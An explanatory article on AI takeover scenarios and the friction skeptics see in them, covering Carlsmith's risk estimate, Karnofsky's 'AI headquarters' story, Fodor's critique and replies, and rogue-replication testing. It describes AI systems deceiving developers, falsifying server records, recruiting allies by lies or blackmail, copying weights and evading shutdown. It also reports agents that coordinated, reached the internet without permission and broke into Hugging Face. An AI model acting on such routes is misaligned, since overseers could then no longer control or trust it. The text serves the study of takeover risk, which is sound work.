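# Real-world friction in AI takeover scenarios: the skeptics' step-by-step case and the replies

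## What a takeover story is and how the friction argument works

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world and humans can no longer reverse it. Novelists and filmmakers told such stories long before philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters began to treat the possibility as a practical risk. The usual worry is about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal might try to acquire them. The people able to switch it off would then be obstacles, even if the system did not hate them.

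A takeover story is a narrative of how a misaligned AI gets from its starting position to that kind of control. Many such stories are detailed at the beginning and sketchy in the middle. For example, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break podcast interviews about AI risk into separate premises. In its breakdown of an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, several premises deal with how an AI in training could find security flaws and reach the internet. A single premise then covers its progress from a poorly supervised computing cluster, through unobserved self-improvement, to being smart enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky has filled in the later steps elsewhere, but this uneven level of detail is typical of takeover stories.

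The friction argument starts with the hurried middle of the takeover story. Critics split the story into the steps that must all succeed (decomposition) and look for friction in each one, meaning anything that would make the step slower, costlier, less reliable or more visible than the story implies. Some critics doubt that a takeover could happen at all, while others conclude only that it would take years instead of days, or that people would see it coming. Those last two conclusions don't rule out a takeover, because a slow plan can still succeed, and so can a visible one if nobody acts to stop it.

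### Takeover, extinction and self-sufficiency

Takeover and human extinction are different outcomes, and an AI would need different things to bring each about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, in which no humans are left alive, from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future but may survive and even prosper. It places an irreversible collapse of civilization between the two, in which some people might survive but would lack the means to rebuild. Takeover is closest to disempowerment, with AI systems holding the control that people have lost.

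To take over while leaving people alive, an AI must be able to defeat every attempt to shut it down or replace it. It can still rely on human miners, electricians and chip engineers as long as they keep working. It may not need to fight. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people gradually hand consequential decisions to AI systems until they have no realistic way to take those decisions back.

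Extinction requires something that reaches people everywhere. Populations live far apart and in different circumstances, and some could adapt after a terrible disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that an argument for extinction has to explain why no population would survive and adapt, not only why the disaster would be large.

An AI that killed everyone too early would also soon stop running, because human workers supply the electricity, spare parts and replacement chips that computers need. An AI that aims to outlast humanity therefore has to become self-sufficient before it attacks, with enough machinery to maintain and multiply itself if every human died. It would probably have to do a great deal of building while people could still see it. Forecasters dispute how soon a self-sufficient AI could exist. An AI whose goal did not depend on its own survival could skip the building.

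### The usual chain, and four kinds of friction

Most takeover stories follow roughly the same steps. The AI obtains computers and money, and gets people to work for it, knowingly or not. With their help it develops new technology, often a weapon, and acquires physical capacity such as laboratories, factories and robots. At some point it overcomes human resistance. Some stories skip or reorder steps. An AI with enough political influence might need no weapon, and one that inherits a highly automated economy might need few human helpers.

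In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an assessment written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith goes through these mechanisms and notes obstacles to most of them. An AI could steal, rent, buy or manufacture computing power, but a chip factory costs billions of dollars. How much money it could gather depends on where it starts and whom it competes with. It could recruit people with payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but he calls the move from seeking power to holding it "non-trivial". He adds that an AI can outperform the best individual workers and still fall short of the best human organizations, which would have advanced tools of their own, including AI systems that do what people want.

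These obstacles fall into four groups: time, materials, coordination and detection. Time is an obstacle when a process is hard to speed up, such as cells dividing, concrete setting or a ship crossing an ocean. Materials are the physical things a plan needs, from purified chemicals and machine tools to electricity. Coordination is hard because a large project needs many suppliers, workers and officials to do the right things in the right order, and people misunderstand, quit, cheat and ask questions. Copies of one AI might coordinate with each other much better than human groups do, as Carlsmith notes, but that advantage shrinks wherever the work depends on people.

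Detection means that people notice an AI is acting against them. Banks, governments, laboratories and computing companies already do a lot of monitoring for their own reasons, and Carlsmith points out that research and manufacturing can require infrastructure that is hard to hide. Detection alone doesn't stop the AI, because somebody still has to act on the warning.

Reducing one of these frictions can make another worse. An AI can save time by ordering from fifty suppliers at once, but that gives fifty firms a chance to become suspicious. It can stay hidden by working through small front companies, but that is slow. So even if every step of a plan is possible, nobody may be able to carry out the whole plan both quickly and in secret.

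### The arithmetic of a chain

The examples here use made-up numbers, not estimates, to show how the reasoning works. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance that the whole plan goes unnoticed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The plan is therefore more likely than not to be discovered, even though each step is likely to go unnoticed.

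Now suppose that a single fact, such as whether anybody is watching at all, settles all ten steps. A plan that passes the first step will then pass the rest, so the chance of staying hidden throughout is 90%. Each step is as likely to succeed as before, but the steps are no longer independent.

Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. For example, the world's monitoring might be equally likely to be poor, so that each step escapes notice 99% of the time, or good, so that each escapes notice 81% of the time. On average, a single step then has a 90% chance of escaping notice, but the whole plan has about a 51% chance, well above the 35% from simply multiplying the steps' average chances. If the first five steps go unnoticed, poor monitoring becomes the more likely explanation, and the sixth step's chance rises from 90% to about 94%.

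The probability that three steps A, B and C all succeed is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked. This rule is a theorem that everyone in the debate can accept, but the numbers are hard to estimate.

### Why fast thinking does not speed everything up

Besides using the risk of detection to estimate whether a plan would succeed, we can calculate how long it would take. This matters because many takeover stories give the AI a large advantage in speed. A serial step cannot begin until another has finished, so extra workers do not remove the wait. The longest chain of serial steps, called the critical path, sets the shortest possible time for the whole plan.

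A project might take human experts ten months, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments and deliveries that cannot be sped up. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in about two and a half days, but the waiting would still take two months. The whole project would go only about 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Carlsmith touches on the same point in a footnote that mentions physical, serial bottlenecks in the development of computer hardware.

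The limit holds only for a fixed plan. A clever planner might run experiments side by side, replace some with simulations, or choose a design that needs fewer of them. If the unavoidable waiting fell from 20% of the original project's time to 5%, the same 100-fold advantage in thinking would make the whole project about 17 times faster. Much of the dispute about speed is therefore about how far an AI could cut the waiting, which has to be settled task by task and can't be derived from the formula.

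### More than one route

Takeover looks hard when every step of a plan must succeed, but having several alternative plans makes it look easier, because only one has to work. If an AI has five independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%.

Independence is again a strong assumption. If all five routes rely on the same stolen computers, they may fail together, and the combined chance could be as low as 10%. A failed first attempt can also warn people, who then look for the second. If each failure halved the chance of the next route, the combined chance would drop from 41% to about 18%.

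Carlsmith finds it plausible that misaligned systems will cause failures of rising severity, such as thefts or seizures of infrastructure, which people manage to contain. Product recalls, new laws or international agreements could follow, much as nuclear accidents contributed to a sharp decline in the use of nuclear power in some countries. But he also says that people would have little time to learn from early failures if AI capabilities grew very quickly. He adds that an AI with long-range goals may behave well for years because an early takeover attempt is not worth the risk of discovery, which would leave people with no failed attempt to learn from.

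People can inflate a risk estimate by listing many routes to the outcome, just as they can deflate it by listing many required steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first error. With twenty independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% if each has a 5% chance, but 18% if each has a 1% chance. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance for an event that has never happened.

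### The multiple-stage fallacy and Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known objection to multiplying step probabilities comes from Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, whose main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him even odds at each, which comes to about a 2% chance overall. By early 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

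Yudkowsky finds several faults in this reasoning. People forget to make the probability of each later stage conditional on the earlier successes, and those who remember seldom adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer moderate numbers, so a long enough list of stages will shrink any probability towards zero. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% will give a ten-stage plan at most about 11%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

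Others thought the label "multiple stage fallacy" unfair. Yudkowsky had called a many-step estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an egregious case. Kaufman had estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival, would work. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and commenters on the exchange did not clearly see any of the alleged errors in his estimate. One complained that the name encourages people to dismiss any staged estimate without finding a mistake in it. Another quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters split questions into stages all the time. That is decent evidence that the method can work, though tournament questions usually resolve within months and give forecasters regular feedback, which nobody gets on takeovers.

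In the assessment that became the test case, Carlsmith broke the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at some important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
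| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| That power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's future potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. He asked readers to treat this figure as tentative. Using higher or lower probabilities for the premises gave results from roughly 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

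In the forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger suggested that the multiple-stage fallacy might explain why Carlsmith's estimate was so far below his own. To him the world looked like one heading for such a catastrophe, so a method that gave about 95% confidence in the opposite had probably gone wrong somewhere. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises describe what must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, when one could equally ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that Carlsmith's framing lowers estimates of the risk.

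Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He granted that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, to see whether the wording was driving the result. His main defense was that a claim that depends on many conditions still depends on them when it isn't split up, but the dependence is hidden. In the same discussion, a forecaster supported him, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance that a dramatic event will follow from a suggestive first step, and that working through the stages usually corrects the estimate downward.

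Both sides have a point. Developers who keep failing to make AI safe would probably also struggle to contain it, so the two premises at 40% in the table are likely to be linked. Carlsmith's numbers are meant to include that link. If he underestimated it and both premises should be at 60%, the product rises from 5% to nearly 12%. That would be an error in his inputs, which readers can find and dispute because he wrote them down.

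In the table, friction bears mainly on the fifth premise, that misaligned power-seeking grows into permanent control. If friction had no effect and that step were certain, Carlsmith's other numbers would give a total probability of about 13%. If friction cut the step to 10%, the total would be a little over 1%. An argument about factories and suppliers can therefore change the total about tenfold without addressing whether anyone will build such a system.

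### Where doubters think the story fails

In an informal series of Twitter polls in 2023, readers tried to find the weak step in an AI's takeover plan. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI was loose on the internet, much faster than people, able to copy itself and intent on killing everyone. Self-improvement and fundamentally new technology were ruled out. The plan had ten steps, including making money, hiring people, preventing rival superintelligences, avoiding a shutdown, taking control, automating infrastructure and finally killing everyone. Readers rated each step assuming the earlier ones had worked.

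Respondents objected most to the step about rivals, which 48.6% expected to fail and 43.7% expected to work. Asked about the plan as a whole, 34.1% favored the AI and 49.1% did not. Multiplying the answers for the separate steps would have given the AI far worse odds, but those answers were correlated. Largely the same respondents, about 30%, rejected each of the last five steps, including those that should have been easy for an AI that had already won. Some seem to have rejected the premise of a superior AI each time instead of judging the ten steps separately, so a list of steps can count the same doubt many times. The respondents were self-selected from one writer's audience, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public.

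Koçak and colleagues offer a broader view of what skeptics argue. The September 2026 revision of their December 2025 study covers nearly eight years of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently extracted each guest's chain of reasoning, and a third reconciled the results. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains without reservation. On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

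Only a minority of the optimists' arguments cite physical constraints. Of 21 optimistic arguments about how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge, ten rest on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Two cite the years it takes to build computing infrastructure. One each cites bottlenecks in self-improvement, the planet's limited energy and materials, AI's dependence on human infrastructure, and the practical expertise needed to make a biological weapon. These arguments come from talk show guests, not from the critics who have worked through takeover stories line by line, and conversation rewards broad claims. Still, the count suggests that most public skepticism is about an earlier step than the friction argument, which assumes a capable AI already exists and is about what it would do next.

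This pattern appears in the researchers' comparison of Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist and an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled. The researchers traced the disagreement to three questions: whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by bad ones, and whether humanity's record of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second try. LeCun mentioned the hands-on expertise that a bioweapon requires, but this was not one of the points where the two men's reasoning conflicted.

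## Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" story and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an AI takeover without superintelligence in a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later essays. Each system can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky argues that they could still kill, enslave or confine everyone because there would be so many of them.

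Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people even though none of them could come to Earth. The comparison works only if the population is huge, so he tries to estimate its size.

### How many copies

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which estimates the computing needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036, and that it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Whoever trained it had enough hardware for 10^30 operations and could use the same hardware again to run copies:

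10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to fit more copies onto the hardware they had.

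A reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running copies. A reply in the comments was that a company able to raise that much for a speculative training run could raise as much again once the run had succeeded. That seems right, but the sum is enormous. In an October 2022 analysis of Karnofsky's story, the pseudonymous writer ukc10014 put the price of 10^30 operations at about $10 trillion in 2021, a tenth of the world's yearly output. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, the same computation would still cost between $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. Cotra's report assumed that developers would be willing to spend about $100 billion on a single training run by 2040.

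The premise also changes if the AI is a language model. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a model has N parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and trains on D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6ND operations and running the model takes about 2N operations per token. One training budget therefore buys this many tokens:

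6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out. If D is 10^13, the developer can generate 3 × 10^13 tokens with the compute used for training. At ten tokens a second, one copy would take 3 × 10^12 seconds to produce them, or roughly 100,000 copy-years. That is about 3,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure. To match his figure, the developer would have to train on about 3 × 10^16 tokens. The rule of thumb leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Counting them would raise the number of copies that the training compute could run.

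A training budget is a poor guide to the number of copies anyway, because a company with many customers also needs a lot of hardware to serve them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the 30 trillion tokens in the illustration would take the company less than two days.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens. By that measure, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which would make the output equal to that of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence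 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, this gives only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. Karnofsky's assumption of 10^14 would give about a million.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, give a newer estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

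Karnofsky's hundreds of millions therefore look high for a single company today, but a few million would be enough for much of his argument. However, Epoch AI counts workers only for the tasks that AI can already do, so its 7 million workers can each do only part of a job and aren't equivalent to 7 million employees.

Large numbers of copies are also hard to hide, so an AI trying to stay hidden would have to give up most of them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second and draws about 700 watts. Even at full efficiency, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need 30 million such chips and about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Chips ten times as efficient would bring that down to 2 gigawatts, which is still far too much to draw unnoticed. On today's chips, 300,000 copies would need about 21 megawatts, an ordinary amount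 for a data center.

### From servers to a headquarters

People could respond to a revolt by switching off the computers. Karnofsky addresses this in an appendix he calls speculative. He expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, and the occasional theft or hack doesn't persuade the world to give them up. But most of their servers are in a few places, and people who recognized the danger could attack those places or cut the power. So the AIs need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without interference.

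The AIs could get a headquarters through human allies, whom they might win over with lies, blackmail or a sincere promise of good treatment once the AIs ruled the world. The allies would make money with the AIs' help and buy or rent the site. On paper it would belong to a person, so the authorities would have little reason to look inside. The AIs might also find security holes in their own developer's servers and falsify the records, so that they appeared to be doing their assigned work while they did something else. If AIs already operated a lot of military equipment, they could defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government.

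The AIs then expand the headquarters by earning money, buying more computers, building factories and developing weapons. They might also get people, knowingly or not, to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky thinks the headquarters could become dangerous enough that countries would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today, and that the AIs' full intentions could stay unclear for a long time. Once the headquarters is strong enough to go on the offensive, AIs elsewhere join in. People can shut down the ones they catch, but doing so means losing the use of their own servers and robots.

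Karnofsky thinks keeping human-level AI scarce wouldn't remove the danger. A single escaped system could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some helpers and grow from there, with little competition for the world's spare computers.

Karnofsky's story includes more routes to takeover than most, but nearly all of them depend on people. Someone has to sign the lease, order the transformers and hire the builders, all at the speed of ordinary business. Karnofsky expects some warning signs. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. A commenter replied that humans could start fighting just as quickly, and that almost all of them would be on the same side, which is seldom true in a civil war. The commenter also admitted that humanity has a mixed record of coordinating on global problems.

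Others asked why AIs built for different purposes would cooperate at all. One answer was that systems developed in very similar ways may be more like each other than like people. Some evidence now suggests that AIs can cooperate without being asked. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coordinating during a test falls far short of keeping a conspiracy together for years, but coordination among copies no longer looks like the weak point of Karnofsky's story.

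### Fodor's critique

In 2022, James Fodor published a critique of takeover stories on the Effective Altruism Forum. He discusses Karnofsky's essay alongside work by Cotra, Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and he thinks all five writers say too little about how an AI would speed up science, build decisive weapons and command large numbers of people.

Fodor objects that these writers treat scientific progress as depending mainly on the number and intelligence of researchers. He doubts the evidence supports this. Ideas build up gradually, and several people often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that a discovery can't be made until the groundwork is there. Part of that groundwork is data, and getting it requires running experiments and building instruments.

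He also rejects AlphaZero as a popular example of rapid machine progress. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level very quickly by playing against itself. Fodor replies that the training was quick but developing the system took far longer. Go is also an unusually convenient problem, because both players see the whole board, they take turns, and one player's gain is the other's loss. A chemist can't run experiments on a new material nearly as fast as AlphaZero can play games of Go.

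Fodor's evidence on weapons comes from large engineering projects. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Chip factories are hugely expensive, and getting a chip from design to manufacture takes years. Fodor concludes that an AI would also need years to design and build a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that assembles products from individual atoms or molecules and that appears in several takeover stories. He argues that a group of people hired over the internet couldn't build one in a few months, however advanced the AI in charge, and that doing it in secret would be harder still, because it would take specialized equipment, raw materials and skilled workers.

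These examples probably overstate the minimum time. Arguments over budgets and specifications slow down peacetime weapons programs, and a determined builder can go much faster. The Manhattan Project produced atomic bombs in about three years. But it had the full support of a rich government and employed more than 100,000 people, and Soviet spies still learned about it. The comparison therefore supports Fodor's point about secrecy more than the one about speed.

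Fodor's third concern is how an AI would get people to obey it. An AI that worked through a human front man would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. It could offer bribes and make threats, but successful leaders have not relied mainly on those. Governments could freeze its money and, if it held territory, blockade it and impose sanctions. Fodor points to Vladimir Putin, who has far more power than an AI could easily acquire and still has great trouble imposing his will. He also asks where an AI would learn to manage people. Humans need years of practice to learn social skills, and many intelligent and wealthy people never learn them well.

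Fodor says that none of these problems is necessarily impossible to overcome, and he asks for detailed research in place of simple sketches. In an appendix he collects the definitions of AI used by the writers he criticizes, which range from Karnofsky's systems, with abilities similar to ours, to Bostrom's superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. He judges that the differences don't matter for his purposes, but they do matter for the replies, some of which work only for a superintelligence.

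### Replies that fit a human-level AI

The longest reply in the comments is probably by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The commenter thanks Fodor for writing about a neglected subject and says there is no science of takeover to consult, but disagrees with almost all of Fodor's argument.

Some of the disagreement can be argued from Karnofsky's premise alone. The commenter says that the number and intelligence of researchers are surely major factors in progress, even if they aren't the only ones. In many industries, prices fall predictably as people invest more effort and gain experience. If ideas accumulate gradually, they will accumulate faster in a society whose members think and communicate faster. The commenter expects AI systems that do research to take a long time to develop, as AlphaZero did, with a series of systems improving over several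 years until one surpassed the best human scientists. That slow development would then happen before the takeover story begins.

These are fair answers to the claim that extra researchers would make little difference, but they don't address physical limits such as how fast a cell culture grows. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion in AI capabilities is a serious possibility, accept that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and regulations have to be followed. They also note that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or struggle to divide it up, which is a particular problem for an argument that relies on the number of researchers.

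Two shorter comments address Fodor's point about data more directly. In one, the commenter argues that AI would also help gather evidence and build tools, so it would speed up more than the desk work in science, but agrees with Fodor that developing major technologies in secret would be difficult. The other comment proposes replacing some experiments with simulations. Physicists already know the laws that govern small systems of atoms, but they lack approximations that work across many kinds of problem. Combining existing approximations is tedious, and neither universities nor companies reward it.

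Simulation suits Karnofsky's AIs better than anything else in the thread, because it requires an enormous amount of patient work but no genius. If it worked, it would remove some of the waiting that holds up their plans. The commenter makes the claim only for some domains and says the technology doesn't exist yet. The AIs would also still need a factory to build any weapon they designed in simulation.

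On leadership, the long reply notes that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne, often without an official title. Some lost power when their figurehead rebelled, but not all did. An AI might not need a figurehead if it could gather followers like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. This shows that an AI could accept the risk of relying on Fodor's front man. It doesn't show how an AI would deal with frozen accounts or blockades, which are problems for hidden rulers too.

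Fodor's question about social skills has held up least well. The commenter predicted that future systems would learn these skills by reading the whole internet and chatting with millions of people, and developers have since built systems in much that way. Experiments have now tested a separate question, how well such systems can persuade people to act.

### Replies that need a superintelligence

The commenter answers the F-35 example with an analogy to speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunners are usually much faster than reasonably good players, even when they don't exploit bugs. Engineers who build something familiar likewise work faster than those building it for the first time. The commenter infers that anyone who is smart enough and knows what they are doing can save a lot of time.

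But speedrunners know the game because they have played it hundreds of times and other players have published the best routes. Nobody has practiced building a nanofactory, so the analogy works only if the AI already has the knowledge that Fodor says it would have to spend years acquiring. The analogy is more convincing for technologies that people already make, because an AI with good records of past projects could avoid many of the mistakes that delayed those projects.

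The commenter argues that an AI might be able to skip the practice because intelligence can substitute for experiment. An AI far more intelligent than the best human geniuses might need only a tiny fraction of the usual experiments. It could start with a million careful hypotheses that fit all the existing evidence and choose the tests that would eliminate them fastest. If fusion, bioengineering, nanofactories and other technologies could each give an AI a huge advantage, this approach would have to work for only one of them.

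That answer to Fodor is coherent, but it doesn't defend Karnofsky. His AIs are about as capable as skilled people, and a hundred million skilled people can't assume that their first design will work. With enough laboratories they can run many experiments at once, but a series in which each experiment depends on the previous one would still take as long.

The commenter expects it to take "somewhere between a day and five years" to get from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots, and guesses that Fodor might say three to ten years. The ranges overlap, so the disagreement is small at the slow end but very large at the fast end. A one-day plan leaves no time to order parts, while a five-year plan has room for most of the delays on Fodor's list and gives people time to notice. The AI is human-level only at the start of the period, and could become far more intelligent before it ends.

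Kokotajlo made the assumption explicit in later comments under his forum name, kokotajlod. He expected a million superintelligences by 2030, because getting to superintelligence is the hard part and a developer who gets there will probably have enough computing power to run a million copies. He thought that with an obedient nation of humans to do the physical work, they could build a specialized automated laboratory in anywhere from less than a year to a few years. He gave a million superintelligences about a 50% chance of being able to develop very powerful nanotechnology within a few years, and admitted that the number was a guess. He thought working covertly would be "significantly harder".

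This combines Karnofsky's argument from numbers with Bostrom's argument from intelligence, and is much stronger than either alone. It also assumes that the AIs control a country from the start. An AI that commands an obedient nation has already solved Fodor's third problem and most of his second, and many people would say it was already a good part of the way to takeover. kokotajlod doesn't claim that AIs would need nanotechnology before taking over, and the long reply to Fodor likewise says that there are easier and safer methods than a military campaign. If so, takeover may not require the weapons that Fodor discusses.

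### Managing the workers, and rival states

Karnofsky's story assumes that a developer would find work for its new AI population almost at once. ukc10014 doubts this, because a manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, create a hierarchy and make sure that people did their tasks in the right order. A thousand robots in a mine are fairly easy to direct, but office workers get in each other's way and have to give customers and regulators a consistent story.

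Management looks like a temporary obstacle, and the analysis suggests several ways around it. Scientific research may divide into separate projects that need little management. Companies would have years to adapt as weaker AI systems spread through the economy, and more capable AIs could supervise the others. The example of the 1,200 agents with their message board suggests that AIs can do some of the organizing themselves.

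Turning ideas into products takes longer. Most inventions need prototypes and components, medicines need clinical trials, and competitors would lobby hard against a company with a human-level AI. ukc10014 notes that the company could borrow against its patents in the meantime. But the first developer might have only six months to two years before others caught up. ukc10014 therefore doubts that anyone could make good use of hundreds of millions of copies in that time, but finds the takeover story's conclusion plausible with fewer.

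On this view, the larger gap in Karnofsky's essay is that it leaves out rival governments. ukc10014, writing in the month the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, expected the competition to become vicious. Each side might see the other's success in AI as a threat to its existence. A government falling behind could steal the technology or sabotage its rival's program, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It might also rush out its own system with little attention to safety. Speculators and states would bid up the price of energy, land and raw materials long before AI systems reached human level.

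Rivalry between governments would create some friction for a misaligned AI. Rival intelligence services are much more motivated than the police to watch an AI laboratory, and they might destroy it for reasons that have nothing to do with takeover. But the rivalry could also provide the AI with a headquarters. A government that feared spies and missiles would put its most important AI work in a hardened site with its own power supply, much like the closed cities where the Soviet Union developed nuclear weapons. It would staff the site with isolated people who cared more about national advantage than about humanity. The AIs would then have a protected base without having to deceive anyone. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the secrecy was protecting the government from its rivals or the AIs from the government.

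## Getting computers and money without a developer's help

An AI without a government site to shelter it or a developer to pay for its hardware would have to find its own computers and keep them running. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a threat model called "rogue replication", in which an AI runs on computers its developer doesn't control and copies itself onto more of them. The AI has to get a copy of itself, earn money, acquire computing power and survive attempts to shut it down.

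An AI doesn't need a factory or new science to get computers and money, so physical friction should be weaker here than at any later step. Researchers can also test much of this step directly, which they can't do with nanofactories.

### Getting hold of the model

A model can run on any sufficiently powerful computer that has its weights, the file that holds its parameters. The leading companies guard the weights of their best models, so a rogue copy could exist only if a person or the model itself stole them. Other companies publish their weights and can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the best models with published weights four to eight months behind the best models with guarded weights. If the gap stays about that size, guarding the weights delays a rogue AI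 with any given ability by less than a year. The delay still helps, because companies would nearly always have better models than a rogue AI that started from published weights.

File size also affects how easily a model can be copied. If a leading model had 10 trillion parameters, each compressed to four bits, its file would be 5 terabytes. Copying it would take about 83 minutes over a data-center connection that carries a gigabyte a second, but 23 days over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed the same way, would take 90 minutes from home. Small models can therefore spread much more easily than large ones, and a developer watching for huge outgoing transfers has a better chance of stopping a large model.

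### What the replication tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that measure the skills rogue replication requires. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks, buying computing power from a cloud company, copying a model onto a new machine and keeping access to that machine. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

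A model that averages 60% across the stages can have a much lower chance of escape. If it had a 90% chance at each of two early stages and 40% at each of two later ones, its average would be 65%, but its chance of getting through all four would be 13%. The tasks were also simplified, and the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

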